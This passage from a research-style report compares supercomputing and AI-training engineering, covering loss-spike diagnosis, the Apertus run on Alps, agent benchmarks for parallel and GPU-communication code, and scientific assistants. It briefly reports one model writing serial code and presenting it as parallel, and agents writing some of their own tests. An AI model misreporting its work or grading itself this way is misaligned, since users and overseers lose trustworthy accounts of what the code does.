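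This rules out the data as the only cause, since the second run used the same batches. Something in the state saved at step 199,500 must have contributed. Optimization could have made that state unstable, but a silent fault between steps 196,000 and 199,500 could also have damaged it, and going back would have fixed either problem. A single fault is less likely because spikes returned a few hundred steps later, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run past them. A machine with a recurring defect could still have caused the spikes. *K2-Horizon* does not report a bit-wise comparison, so the cause remains unknown.

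If skipping the batches around a spike makes it disappear, those batches were a trigger, but others may set off the next spike. When Chen and colleagues skipped the triggering batches and restored the optimizer's earlier state, they only postponed the spikes. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter K2 models trained on the same batches at every step, yet the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one 105, counting those in discarded training. Bad data alone cannot explain such a difference. A better test runs the suspicious batches from an earlier checkpoint, and other batches from the suspicious checkpoint.

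The last step is to change the optimizer. An engineer can lower the learning rate or β₂, tighten the clipping, or compute the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic. If the 32-bit layer alone prevents the spike in repeated runs, rounding was probably involved. Preventing it with a lower learning rate is weaker evidence about the cause, because a lower rate also reduces the harm a corrupted gradient can do. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, a fault that would have stopped learning entirely caused a series of smaller spikes when clipping was used. A run that becomes stable after such a change may therefore still be using a defective chip.

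Engineers often do not find the cause. An intermittent fault may not recur during a test, and a non-deterministic program gives no exact result to compare against. It is then sensible to resume from an earlier checkpoint, replace any suspect machines and record the cause as unknown.

### How a diverging simulation differs

Simulations can diverge for the same mathematical reason as training. When a simple program computes how heat spreads along a rod, each time step multiplies the most jagged pattern of errors by 1 − 4r. Here r = DΔt/Δx², where D is the rate at which heat spreads, Δt is the time step and Δx is the cell width. If r = 0.6, the factor is −1.4, as in the gradient descent example. The programmer knows D, Δt and Δx and can choose r below ½ before the run starts, but nobody knows the curvature of a language model's loss in advance.

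Conservation laws give the simulation programmer a second advantage. In many codes, whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the total stays constant apart from rounding, even while the calculation diverges. An unstable run might turn four cells with about 5 units each into 8, 2, 8 and 2, but the total is still 20. A flipped bit that turns one 5 into 2.5 reduces the total to 17.5. The programmer can often tell a hardware fault or a bug from an unstable time step by adding up the cells. This check misses errors in the flow between cells, because the same wrong amount leaves one cell and enters its neighbour.

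Training has no such total, since the weights and the loss are supposed to change, but some parts of it obey exact rules. If a program adds up the rows of a matrix A and multiplies the result by B, it should get the sum of the rows of AB. Numerical programmers have used this checksum since the 1980s. Ma and colleagues tried it on their faulty nodes, and it did not find errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that the checksum works for matrix products but does not extend easily to non-linear operations such as softmax. Copies of the model in data parallelism should also have identical weights, but comparing them cannot reveal a bad gradient that has already entered the average.

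The reliable alternative is to do the same computation twice. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 64 copies, this would need about 1.6 percent more hardware and check each copy once every 64 steps.

An HPC engineer already knows how to make a program deterministic, replay a failure and narrow it down to one machine, so an assistant for scientific computing needs these skills too. The Adam optimizer's delayed reaction can be derived in three lines of algebra. But it takes experience with training runs to know that skipping batches may only postpone a spike, or that computing the loss more precisely can make logits grow faster.

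A team can get through a run without being able to tell faulty hardware from unstable optimization. Whenever the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps and passed 1.2 at least once, the K2 Team's monitor rolled the run back to a checkpoint without looking for the cause. When it kept returning to the same checkpoint, an engineer chose an earlier one. The deepest rollback on the largest model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the run.

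## What a supercomputing centre had to learn to train a language model

In 2025 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which also serves weather forecasters and many other scientists, supported the training of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model. If the engineering of large-scale AI training is a separate field from supercomputing, the centre's engineers should have met many problems that were new to them. Coles and colleagues, most of whom work at the centre, describe the problems in enough detail that we can count them.

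### The run and its speed

The centre's main machine, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a CPU. It reached full capacity in 2024 and is one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025). Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took more than 6 million GPU-hours, first on 2,048 GPUs and later on 4,096.

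At the larger scale, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. The engineers also measured strong scaling, the speedup from adding GPUs while keeping the batch fixed. They found that 4,096 GPUs ran roughly 102 times as fast as 32, about 80 percent of the 128-fold speedup that perfect scaling would have given. The estimate of total arithmetic in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) implies that each GPU performed about 325 trillion operations per second, a third of the chip's nominal peak.

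The machine was less good at sustaining full speed. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days on 4,096 GPUs, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues give 90 days as a realistic figure once overheads are included. That is equivalent to running at full speed 65 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 97 percent effective training time in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The gap persisted in the next version of the model, where startup, checkpoints and stalls reduced the larger model's effective speed by roughly 30 percent (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

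### Sorting the problems

The table sorts 26 technical problems from the engineers' account into three kinds. Ordinary systems problems could also have occurred in a large simulation on the same machine. Training software problems involve programs written or tuned for AI, but an engineer could solve them without knowing how models learn. Learning problems are those an engineer can notice only by judging whether training is going as it should.

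| Kind of work | Problem | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary systems work (15)** | Web requests looked like an attack to internet providers | Changed procedures and monitoring |
| | Converting text to tokens overloaded shared storage | Coordinated with the users running it |
| | Training data arrived at uneven speed | Moved it to solid-state drives |
| | Software images of 20 GB loaded slowly | Striped them across storage servers |
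| | Network control messages waited behind bulk data | Changed their traffic class |
| | Versions of network libraries did not match | Fixed a tested combination |
| | A race condition in the Linux kernel crashed nodes | Patched the GPU driver |
| | Very large memory pages slowed the run | Let users turn them off |
| | File caches filled GPU memory | Emptied them before each job |
| | Automatic page migration flooded CPU cores with interrupts | Turned it off |
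| | System processes took GPU memory | Confined them to CPU memory |
| | Memory used power that the GPU cores needed | Shifted the power budget |
| | Checkpoints cost time and disturbed other storage traffic | Used the Young–Daly formula and separate disks |
| | The run outlasted the time limit on jobs | Chained jobs automatically |
| | Unhealthy nodes spoiled job starts | Began testing nodes first |
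| **Work on training software (10)** | The activation function would not compile | Wrote a custom kernel |
| | Nvidia's run-time compiler crashed | Installed a newer version |
| | Nodes competed for a shared cache of compiled kernels | Gave each node its own |
| | Gradients travelled in many small messages | Enlarged the buckets |
| | The pipeline limited throughput | Went from two to five layers per virtual stage |
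| | Reinforcement-learning libraries did not work together | Automated building and testing |
| | Programs chose the same network port | Fixed the port assignment |
| | Built-in timeouts were too short | Made them adjustable |
| | Reinforcement learning ran short of memory | Split the model and tuned batch sizes |
| | Every GPU read the whole model from storage | Read it once and sent it over the network |
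| **Learning (1)** | Delayed embedding gradients destabilized training | Removed the delay |

Merging related problems would change the totals but hardly affect the balance between the groups. The memory shortage in reinforcement learning could arguably move to the last group, because batch size also affects learning. The compiler crash could move out of that group, because simulation programs also compile kernels at run time.

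Many of the ordinary faults did serious damage only at large scale. Programs on Alps exchange small control messages as well as bulk data, and the network library sent some of these messages in the default traffic class, where they waited behind the bulk data when the network was congested. The engineers found this by timing collective operations on growing numbers of nodes. Another fault was a race condition in the Linux kernel. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps still contained it.

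The activation function shows how little an engineer needs to know about a model to write software for it. Apertus applies a function called xIELU between the two matrices in each feed-forward block:

f(x) = αₚx² + 0.5x for x > 0,

f(x) = αₙ(eˣ − 1 − x) + 0.5x for x ≤ 0,

where training adjusts αₚ and αₙ. The researchers' Python version failed to compile in some software environments, which stopped the program from running at all. CSCS engineers replaced it with a GPU kernel and then made the kernel about 20 percent faster. They needed the formula and its derivatives, and could treat it like any other element-wise function.

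Understanding the port collisions required only probability. In reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, several programs on each node chose a port number at random. If two of them clash on 0.6 percent of nodes, a job on 256 nodes has a 0.994²⁵⁶, or 21 percent, chance of avoiding a clash. About 79 percent of jobs would therefore fail, close to the 78 percent that Coles and colleagues report.

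The one learning problem concerned the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Megatron-LM, the training framework, delayed computing the embedding's gradient. Late in training, the length of the overall gradient grew. Coles and colleagues write that this destabilized the run until they removed the delay, while Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention only spurious metrics and describe the main runs as extremely stable. Either way, someone had to know that the gradient's length should not behave like that. But once someone suspected the delay, a simulation programmer could have tested it like any other change of schedule, by comparing gradients with and without it.

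### Learning problems outside the engineers' account

Only one of the 26 problems was about learning. This count understates how much knowledge of learning mattered, because machine-learning researchers at two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, dealt with most such questions and described them in their own report.

Partway through training a smaller Apertus model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers switched its matrix products to FP8 to speed up training. Throughput rose by 26 percent and the loss by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss rose much more, a problem that a speed test could not have revealed, and the team went back to BF16. If they discarded all the FP8 training, the experiment used about 9,500 GPU-hours, a small amount for a project of this size.

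The number of GPUs also depended partly on a finding about how models learn. After 4.4 trillion tokens, the team doubled both the batch size and the number of nodes for the 70-billion-parameter model. They cited research, including work by Merrill and colleagues, which found that larger batches work better later in training, a reason to wait that an engineer would not have had from knowledge of the machine alone.

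Choosing the recipe probably saved more computing time than any single repair to the system. The researchers tested each major change on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones in a 3-billion-parameter model, which reached the same loss as a well-tuned conventional model with 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens. Nobody tested the saving at 70 billion parameters, but if it held there and each token took the same computing time under both recipes, the conventional one would have needed another 2.6 to 4 million GPU-hours.

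Lowering the learning rate at the end of training usually improves a model clearly, but it improved the 70-billion-parameter model only a little. The researchers suspected that the learning rate had been too low throughout, and they had no time in the schedule to try other values at that scale.

### What the centre did not supply

The Apertus researchers, not CSCS, adapted the training framework from a copy of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. They also chose the architecture and the optimizer, and wrote the launch scripts that set the batch size, the learning rate and the parallel layout. Their report lists 12 contributors under pretraining, none of them from CSCS, and 16 under infrastructure, 15 of them from CSCS.

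This division of labour does not exactly follow the boundary between the two fields. The researchers' recipe included the parallel layout, which an HPC programmer could have chosen, while CSCS engineers changed the pipeline and wrote the activation kernel. The CSCS engineers also had help from Nvidia and from HPE, the manufacturer of Alps, whose engineers co-wrote their account.

### Different needs and different knowledge

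Coles and colleagues state that the AI researchers' needs "differ fundamentally from those of traditional HPC domains". They mention rapid prototyping, very large amounts of data, and the freedom to change software down to the drivers. This is convincing as a claim about how a centre must run its machine. CSCS let the researchers bring their own software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. It also gave them a separate part of Alps that engineers could reconfigure without disturbing other users, extended the job time limit to 48 hours, and kept spare nodes ready.

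None of these measures requires knowledge of how a model learns. Some simulations, such as the cosmology run on Frontier, also need thousands of nodes for days, and CSCS had been developing container software for HPC for years before Apertus.

Later in the same account, the engineers call large-scale training "fundamentally a systems problem". They found that stability and performance depended more on how operating systems, drivers, memory, networks and storage interacted than on the model's architecture. This is weak evidence about the whole project, because people who run infrastructure are likely to see mostly infrastructure problems. It is much better evidence about their own part of the work, and the skills they describe there are those of a supercomputing centre.

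### Earlier runs on scientific machines

Other teams had already trained language models on scientific supercomputers, often with software developed elsewhere. *FinGPT* (2023) describes Finnish language models trained on up to 192 nodes of the LUMI supercomputer with an existing framework, Megatron-DeepSpeed. The team modified the code mainly to make it run on LUMI's AMD chips, which included adapting kernels written for Nvidia GPUs.

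*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes similar work to port training software to Frontier, and a search for the best combination of parallel methods for models of up to a trillion parameters. In a benchmark of the trillion-parameter model, 1,024 AMD GPUs reached 32 percent of their peak speed, close to the figure for Apertus.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports tests of AxoNN, another open-source framework that can be used instead of Nvidia's, with a 320-billion-parameter model. On 32,768 of Frontier's processors, counting each AMD GPU as two, it reached 22 percent of peak performance. This is better evidence than Apertus that people outside the big AI companies can build a training framework that works on a scientific machine.

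Frontier's hardware also affected the choice of optimizer. Its network was slow compared with those of machines built for AI, so the developers of MatGPT, a language model for materials science, used very large batches to communicate less often. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) explains that they chose LAMB, a variant of Adam that adjusts the learning rate for each layer, to limit the harm large batches do to the model. An HPC engineer could have seen the need for large batches from the network's specifications, but would have had to look up LAMB.

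### What one success with borrowed software proves

Apertus shows that supercomputing engineers can get a general scientific machine to train a large language model when others supply the training framework and recipe. Almost everything they had to fix was systems work, so an AI assistant that could do their job would need little beyond what a good simulation assistant already has.

The Apertus run is poor evidence about whether they could have written the framework. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports experiments on at most 512 GPUs, and Nvidia had years to extend the software before Apertus used it on eight times as many. Any argument that an HPC programmer could derive the framework's methods has to rest on the methods themselves. One success also doesn't show how often such projects fail, since a centre that gave up would be less likely to publish an account.

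Apertus also doesn't show how the engineers would have managed without machine-learning researchers. A better test would give a supercomputing team the framework without the recipe and compare the finished model with one trained by specialists. Outside a test, though, the team could download the recipe, because the Apertus researchers published their code and launch scripts. An assistant could run these without understanding why the learning rate was chosen.

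Changing the training recipe is harder, even for specialists. For Apertus 1.5, announced in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026), the teams continued training both models and added images and sound. Some of the systems problems returned in new forms. Throughput on 256 nodes fell about tenfold, but only after a restart from a checkpoint. CSCS engineers traced the slowdown to a limit in the network software, and their experience from the first campaign helped them find it faster.

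The researchers had to discard their first run of the 8-billion-parameter model. They had doubled its peak learning rate because small experiments favoured the higher value, but that result did not carry over to the larger model. Their scripts had also silently left out much of the English text, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across personal directories. The loss on text later recovered, but the benchmark scores did not. Xu and colleagues do not say how much of the damage each mistake caused.

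To choose a learning rate for the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers resumed training from an earlier checkpoint with the original data and compared several values. They found that doubling the rate was the right choice. Tens of billions of tokens were enough for a reliable comparison, and every 10 billion took roughly 4,000 GPU-hours.

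## How far AI agents get from parallel programming to training code

The engineers at CSCS needed little knowledge of machine learning to support the Apertus run. An AI assistant in their place would have to write and repair the same kinds of code. Researchers have tested AI agents on both scientific code and training code. These agents are models that can edit files, run programs and revise their work. If both kinds of code require the same skill, the agents' errors on training code should be ordinary parallel programming errors.

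### Scientific code

In task-based programming, the programmer divides a calculation into tasks and states which tasks need the results of which others. A runtime system then starts each task on a free processor core once its inputs are ready. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on seven numerical problems, from approximating π to factorizing a large matrix. For each problem, each model wrote one serial program and one program in each of four task-based frameworks, making 35 programs per model. The model could compile and test its work for up to two hours. A program counted as correct only if it gave the right answer on new, larger inputs with every number of threads tested, from 1 to 64.

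In these tests, from November 2026, three of the five models got 63 to 86 percent of the programs right. The other two rarely compiled their code, and one got six programs right while the other got none. Of the 108 programs that an agent had compiled at least once, 90 gave correct results, compared with 5 of the 67 it had never compiled. The best programs were also fast. One multiplied two matrices in 0.159 seconds, compared with 0.176 seconds for OpenBLAS, a standard hand-tuned library.

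Bantel and colleagues conclude that success depended more on how familiar the framework was than on how hard the algorithm was. Their results only partly support this. The three capable models got 17 of 21 programs right in OpenMP, which has many public examples, and 11 of 21 in TTG, which has few. But they got all 12 parallel versions of a simple vector operation right and only 4 of 12 for Cholesky factorization, whose tasks depend on each other in a complicated order. The success rate varied more between problems (33 to 100 percent) than between frameworks (52 to 81 percent). Some of the failures on hard problems came from one model that wrote serial code and presented it as parallel.

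All these programs ran on a single machine with shared memory, so they sent no messages between nodes. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 722 problems in three tracks: short loops, scientific computing and machine learning. The scientific track includes 47 kernels from production codes and simplified versions of them, in fields such as weather, fusion and molecular dynamics. The same judge grades every track by running each answer on hidden inputs and timing it.

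In one of the loops, each entry of an array depends on the entry K places earlier. If K is 3, entries 0, 3, 6 and so on form one chain, and the program can compute the three chains at the same time. If K is 1, there is only one chain, and the program needs a scan, a classical algorithm that computes running results in parallel. The model Kimi-K2.7 wrote a program that combined both methods and ran 34.6 times as fast as the baseline.

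In the machine-learning track, three open-weight models wrote distributed versions of neural networks for up to 16 GPUs on four nodes, using RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL. With some hints about RCCL, Qwen3.8-27B wrote code that was faster than PyTorch's own distributed version on 16 GPUs in 8 of 11 answers, and 1.56 times as fast on average. The other two models, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B, reached only 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed. Qwen3.8-27B was also among the best models in Bantel and colleagues' study, so at least one fairly small model is good at parallel programming in both settings. The judge checked only outputs and speed, not whether a network learned well.

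### Communication between GPUs

Models did much worse when they had to write the communication themselves instead of calling a library. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 problems from real software, including the training frameworks Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. In each problem, the model gets a working PyTorch program that uses the NCCL library and must replace it with a GPU kernel that reads and writes other GPUs' memory directly over NVLink. In June 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 28 problems at the first attempt and 36 within three. On 27 of those 36, its kernel was faster than the original program.

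| Type of problem | Number | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single collectives | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Context parallelism | 12 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Tensor parallelism | 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert parallelism | 11 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Sharding | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Data parallelism | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Division of the vocabulary | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence and pipeline parallelism | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
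| Graphs, spatial data and other | 13 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| **Solved within three attempts** | **87** | **36** | **31** | **30** |

Together AI attributes the successes to familiarity, because they cluster in patterns that are common in open-source code. This explanation fits the results for single collectives and context parallelism. It fits tensor parallelism poorly, because no model solved more than 3 of the 17 problems even though public code has contained tensor parallelism for years.

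Beating the original programs was also a modest achievement, because more than 90 percent of them used less than half of the hardware's peak capacity, according to the conference version of *ParallelKernelBench*. In one example, the original program took 321 microseconds and the model's kernel took 88, but the hardware limit was 5 microseconds.

*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets 101 tasks in GPU communication, both within a node and between nodes. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 was again the best model. It solved 57.4 percent of the tasks, but only 30.7 percent with code at least 95 percent as fast as an expert's.

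GPT-5.5's results depended strongly on the library. It solved about 17 of the 41 tasks that used three specialized libraries (41 percent), compared with 68 percent of the rest. One task required two kernels of fewer than ten lines each, written with a research library called ThunderKittens, and only two of the seven models succeeded. On another task, which used Microsoft's MSCCL++ library, none of the seven produced code that compiled, because they invented functions and header files or left out ones they needed.

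### What the models get wrong

Together AI identifies three difficulties besides unfamiliar interfaces: coordinating ranks, partitioning data and ordering collectives. A rank is the number that identifies each process in a parallel program.

Coordination fails when one GPU reads data before another has finished writing it. Suppose GPU 0 writes a partial sum into GPU 1's memory. GPU 1 must wait for a signal that the write is complete, or it may read whatever was there before. Without that signal, the program may pass one test and fail the next, depending on which GPU is faster on that run.

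A partitioning error makes a rank access the wrong part of the data. For example, if four GPUs split a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens evenly, each holds 8,000. Token 20,000 is on GPU 2, counting from 0, at position 20,000 − 2 × 8,000 = 4,000. A kernel that doesn't subtract the offset tries to read position 20,000 in a table with 8,000 entries.

Every rank must call collectives in the same order. If GPU 0 starts an all-reduce of array A while GPU 1 starts one of array B, they may wait for each other forever. If the arrays have the same size, the program may instead add A to B and continue with a meaningless result.

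Every MPI programmer learns to avoid these errors, and none of them involves misunderstanding how models learn. The same kind of mistake appeared in the scientific tests. In one Cholesky program, the agent had to declare which blocks of the matrix each task used, but it named temporary variables that pointed to the blocks instead of the blocks themselves, so the runtime did not enforce the order in which the tasks had to run.

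Failures caused by unfamiliar interfaces are hard to distinguish from failures caused by faulty reasoning. In one CommBench task, some GPU threads produce data and others must wait at a barrier before using it. All seven models failed. Ma, Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples for the barrier instructions, which Nvidia introduced with its Hopper chips. That explains why some models got the instructions themselves wrong. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made a coordination error by letting the consuming threads run before the producing threads.

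Feedback helps with some of this. When Together AI let Gemini 3 Pro compile, test and revise its kernels, it solved 35 problems, compared with 24 on the first attempt and 30 within three attempts without feedback. Progress stopped after about 20 revisions, and the remaining failures were mostly in coordination, ordering and the choice of transfer method. Feedback helped more in CommBench, where Ma, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as many rounds of correction as the price of one GPT-5.5 attempt would buy. The two models then solved 66 and 61 percent of the tasks, more than GPT-5.5 had.

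These weaknesses offer little help to anyone who wants to withhold training knowledge. An assistant that gets better at coordinating processes will get better at both scientific simulation and AI training. Withholding the manuals of communication libraries would also hurt work on simulation programs such as GROMACS. And a user can supply some of what was withheld by pasting a header file into the prompt, which is the kind of help Ma, Li and colleagues recommend.

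### Newer models

Both communication benchmarks tested models from spring 2026, so their scores probably understate what agents can do now. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) shows how quickly such scores change. It tests agents on extending a compiler for sparse and dense arrays, which are common in both science and machine learning. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 42.7 percent of the 199 tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.7, completed 64.8 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.4. The agents wrote some of the tests themselves, so a pass does not guarantee that a new feature works in every case. The tasks that both of the best agents failed often required changes throughout the compiler, while additions that fitted its existing structure were easier.

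Agents were already very good at writing kernels that do not have to coordinate several GPUs. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, won a kernel-writing contest in May with code written entirely by agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The same models solved little more than a third of *ParallelKernelBench* in three attempts, though in the contest people directed the work. In July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's newer model Fable had achieved an 18.7-fold speedup with a megakernel, which fuses a long series of operations into one program.

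A high score on such tests does not guarantee a fast training run. *FastKernels* (2026) points out that *ParallelKernelBench* and CommBench score each program in isolation, and reports that kernels perform measurably differently when combined into larger parts of a model.

### Agents in a whole training run

*No Second Run*, a November 2026 report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes agents working throughout the training of a language model, 801-30B-A3B. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. A newly formed team trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months, after two pilot runs that stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.

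The agents could search the run's internal measurements, its evaluation results, more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and the history of 106 settings. They helped diagnose five problems that each involved more than one team's work. The table's last column gives the main kind of knowledge each diagnosis seems to require.

| Symptom | Remedy | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| In the first pilot, all layers spread tokens too evenly over the experts; in the second, a few layers spread them far too unevenly | Balanced the load over the whole batch instead of each microbatch | Learning |
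| The sizes of weights and gradients followed different trends in different parts of the model | Changed which parts used the Muon optimizer and which used AdamW, a variant of Adam | Learning |
| The router's scores behaved abnormally | Stopped weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, for some parameters | Learning |
| Pilot models produced advertisements | Filtered the training text more strictly | Mostly text analysis |
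| A run resumed with a different number of model copies read its data in a different order | Restored the original order | Ordinary systems work |

Three of the five are about learning, compared with one of the 26 problems in the CSCS engineers' account. That account left most questions about learning to the machine-learning researchers.

In the load-balancing case, the agents tracked each layer's MaxVio, which is the busiest expert's excess over the average load, divided by that average. In the second pilot, MaxVio for the whole model looked normal, but layer 15's exceeded 14, so its busiest expert was handling more than 15 times the average number of tokens. The agents compared the timing of such anomalies with changes to the code and settings, and traced the problem to a new version of the balancing penalty and its interaction with the optimizer.

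The team then cut the penalty to a hundredth of its original strength, reduced the learning rate from 0.0027 to 0.0005, and moved the router from Muon to AdamW. In the main run, layer 15's MaxVio was about 5 after 3 trillion tokens. It later rose sharply again while progress on the benchmarks slowed. The team changed several settings at once without testing them separately, so the agents' diagnosis is plausible but unproven.

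Tracing bad data required less understanding of how models learn. When asked for a dinner recommendation, a pilot model responded with a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. Agents wrote a program to detect this pattern, searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data and traced the fault to a set of synthetic questions. People decided which faults to investigate first and approved the repairs.

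The team says such diagnoses can take months, and that with the agents all five took about a month. It had no comparable run without agents, so the time saved is an impression rather than a measurement. The report is still good evidence that agents can do much of the searching in a real training run. It does not show whether the agents could have recognized a suspicious MaxVio value without having learned about mixture-of-experts models, or whether a one-sentence explanation would have been enough.

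### Engineering and research judgement

Agents are better at tasks with a checkable answer than at deciding what is worth trying. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested both abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

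In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate changes in how a training program runs from changes in how the model learns. In August 2026 they gave agents ten research projects, each with a working training method. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve each method. The researchers then ran the agent's code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a scale where the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

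The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts did worse than the original method. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning method and adjusted things like settings, training time or model capacity. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed the method or its data averaged 0.226. Telling agents to change the method more often might not raise their scores, because agents that reasoned longer made such changes more often and also scored higher overall.

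The low average also exaggerates the agents' weakness, because a perfect score on some tasks would require a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty, which is impossible. Chi and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether people would have done better in four hours.

An agent could train a model without inventing a better method, by following a published recipe such as the one for Apertus. Weak research judgement therefore limits how far an agent could advance the field on its own much more than it limits the agent's ability to operate a training cluster.

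### The missing experiment

All the models in these tests are general ones, which have learned about machine learning as well as parallel programming. When one of them writes a good distributed training program, nobody can tell whether it derived the method from its knowledge of supercomputing or remembered it. None of the tests measures how well a model would do if it were excellent at scientific computing and had never read about training. An experiment could measure this as follows:

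1. Train two models on the same text, but replace the material about machine learning in one model's data with an equal amount of other scientific text.
2. Test both on scientific code, for example with the scientific track of HPCAgent-Bench. The comparison is useful only if both are good at it and score about equally.
3. Give both the same training tasks, described in equations and without the vocabulary of machine learning. Some should have exact answers, such as sharding an optimizer's state, overlapping an all-reduce with computation or writing an attention kernel.
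4. Judge other tasks by the trained model's loss, such as choosing a batch size or the number of steps between exchanges. Add a loss spike with a planted cause, which could be a faulty chip or an unstable optimizer.
5. Repeat the tasks with the libraries' documentation, and then with a two-page introduction to training as well.

Suppose the general model solves 70 percent of the scientific tasks and 50 percent of the training tasks. If the other model solves 68 and 48 percent, supercomputing skill was enough, but if it solves 68 and 20 percent, the missing text mattered. If the two-page introduction then raises its score on the training tasks from 20 to 45 percent, any user could undo most of the protection. The researchers should report exact tasks separately from those judged by loss, because an average could hide a large gap in the second group.

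The experiment would need many tasks. With 87 problems, two models that each solve about half could differ by 15 percentage points by chance. Giving both models the same problems and repeating each attempt would reduce this uncertainty. Budanaz and colleagues found a similar limit for speed. With one attempt at each of 40 kernels, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times.

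The computing required is a greater obstacle. The capable models in Bantel and colleagues' study had 27 to 35 billion parameters, and training a model like 801-30B-A3B takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. The experiment needs two such training runs. Removing the right text is also difficult.

A cheaper test could use an existing model and a training technique that researchers published after the model's training data ended. Given a description of the problem, such as slow links between groups of processors, the model would try to devise a solution as good as the published one. A failure would suggest that the technique is hard to derive even with a general knowledge of machine learning, so a model without that knowledge would probably fail too. A success would not show whether the solution came from the model's knowledge of supercomputing or of machine learning.

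## What a scientific assistant needs to know, and where a line could be drawn

Anyone who wants to train a model without machine-learning text must first decide what counts as machine learning. A sensible boundary depends on what scientists use an assistant for, and existing assistants are good evidence of that.

### What scientists ask for

Much of what supercomputer users ask has little to do with parallel programming. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) describes an assistant for Purdue University's clusters, trained on 11,244 questions and answers from old help-desk tickets. Many tickets are about accounts, storage space and access, and others are about failed jobs or software modules that won't load. Staff had often solved the problem by making a change that only they could make, so the team rewrote those answers to explain how to request it.

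The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs a similar assistant called AskALCF. Its sample questions are more technical, and include a request for a job script to run on eight nodes in the same rack and a question about how to assign processes to CPU cores. *Enhancing HPC User Support with Generative AI and RAG* (2026) describes an assistant for users of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

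Other assistants work on the scientists' programs. *IOAgent* (2026) describes one that reads a record of a program's file accesses and explains why they are slow. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) presents agents that translate old Fortran into code that runs on GPUs from several manufacturers. *CelloAI* (2025), a paper on a coding assistant for particle physics, cites a tool that translates between OpenMP, which divides work among CPU threads, and CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs. At best, 85 percent of that tool's translations succeeded. In *HARGO*, Li and Tian (2027) trained a small model to find data races, errors in which the result depends on which of two threads reaches a piece of memory first.

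### Training as ordinary user support

None of these tasks requires machine learning, but supercomputing centres also help users train models, and their documentation covers both kinds of work together. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *HPC-LLM*, built between 9,000 and 24,000 training examples, mostly by having a language model write questions and answers about pages from more than 80 American university computing portals. The topics they list include distributed training, job scheduling and storage. They also wrote 30 examples by hand, which cover data parallelism in PyTorch, MPI and file systems. About 50 more, on choosing and using GPUs, include sharding, tensor and pipeline parallelism, and kernel tuning.

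The data set shows what its developers regard as normal HPC support. It is weaker evidence of what their assistant can do, because they scored answers by similarity of wording and meaning, without running the commands or asking experts to check them. An older data set that Li and Tian used has only four tasks, one of which is answering questions about MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware.

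The guides that centres write for their users contain the same mixture. *Distributed Training*, from the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, explains data, tensor and pipeline parallelism and when to use each. NERSC's *Training Libraries* does the same for FSDP, DeepSpeed and Megatron.

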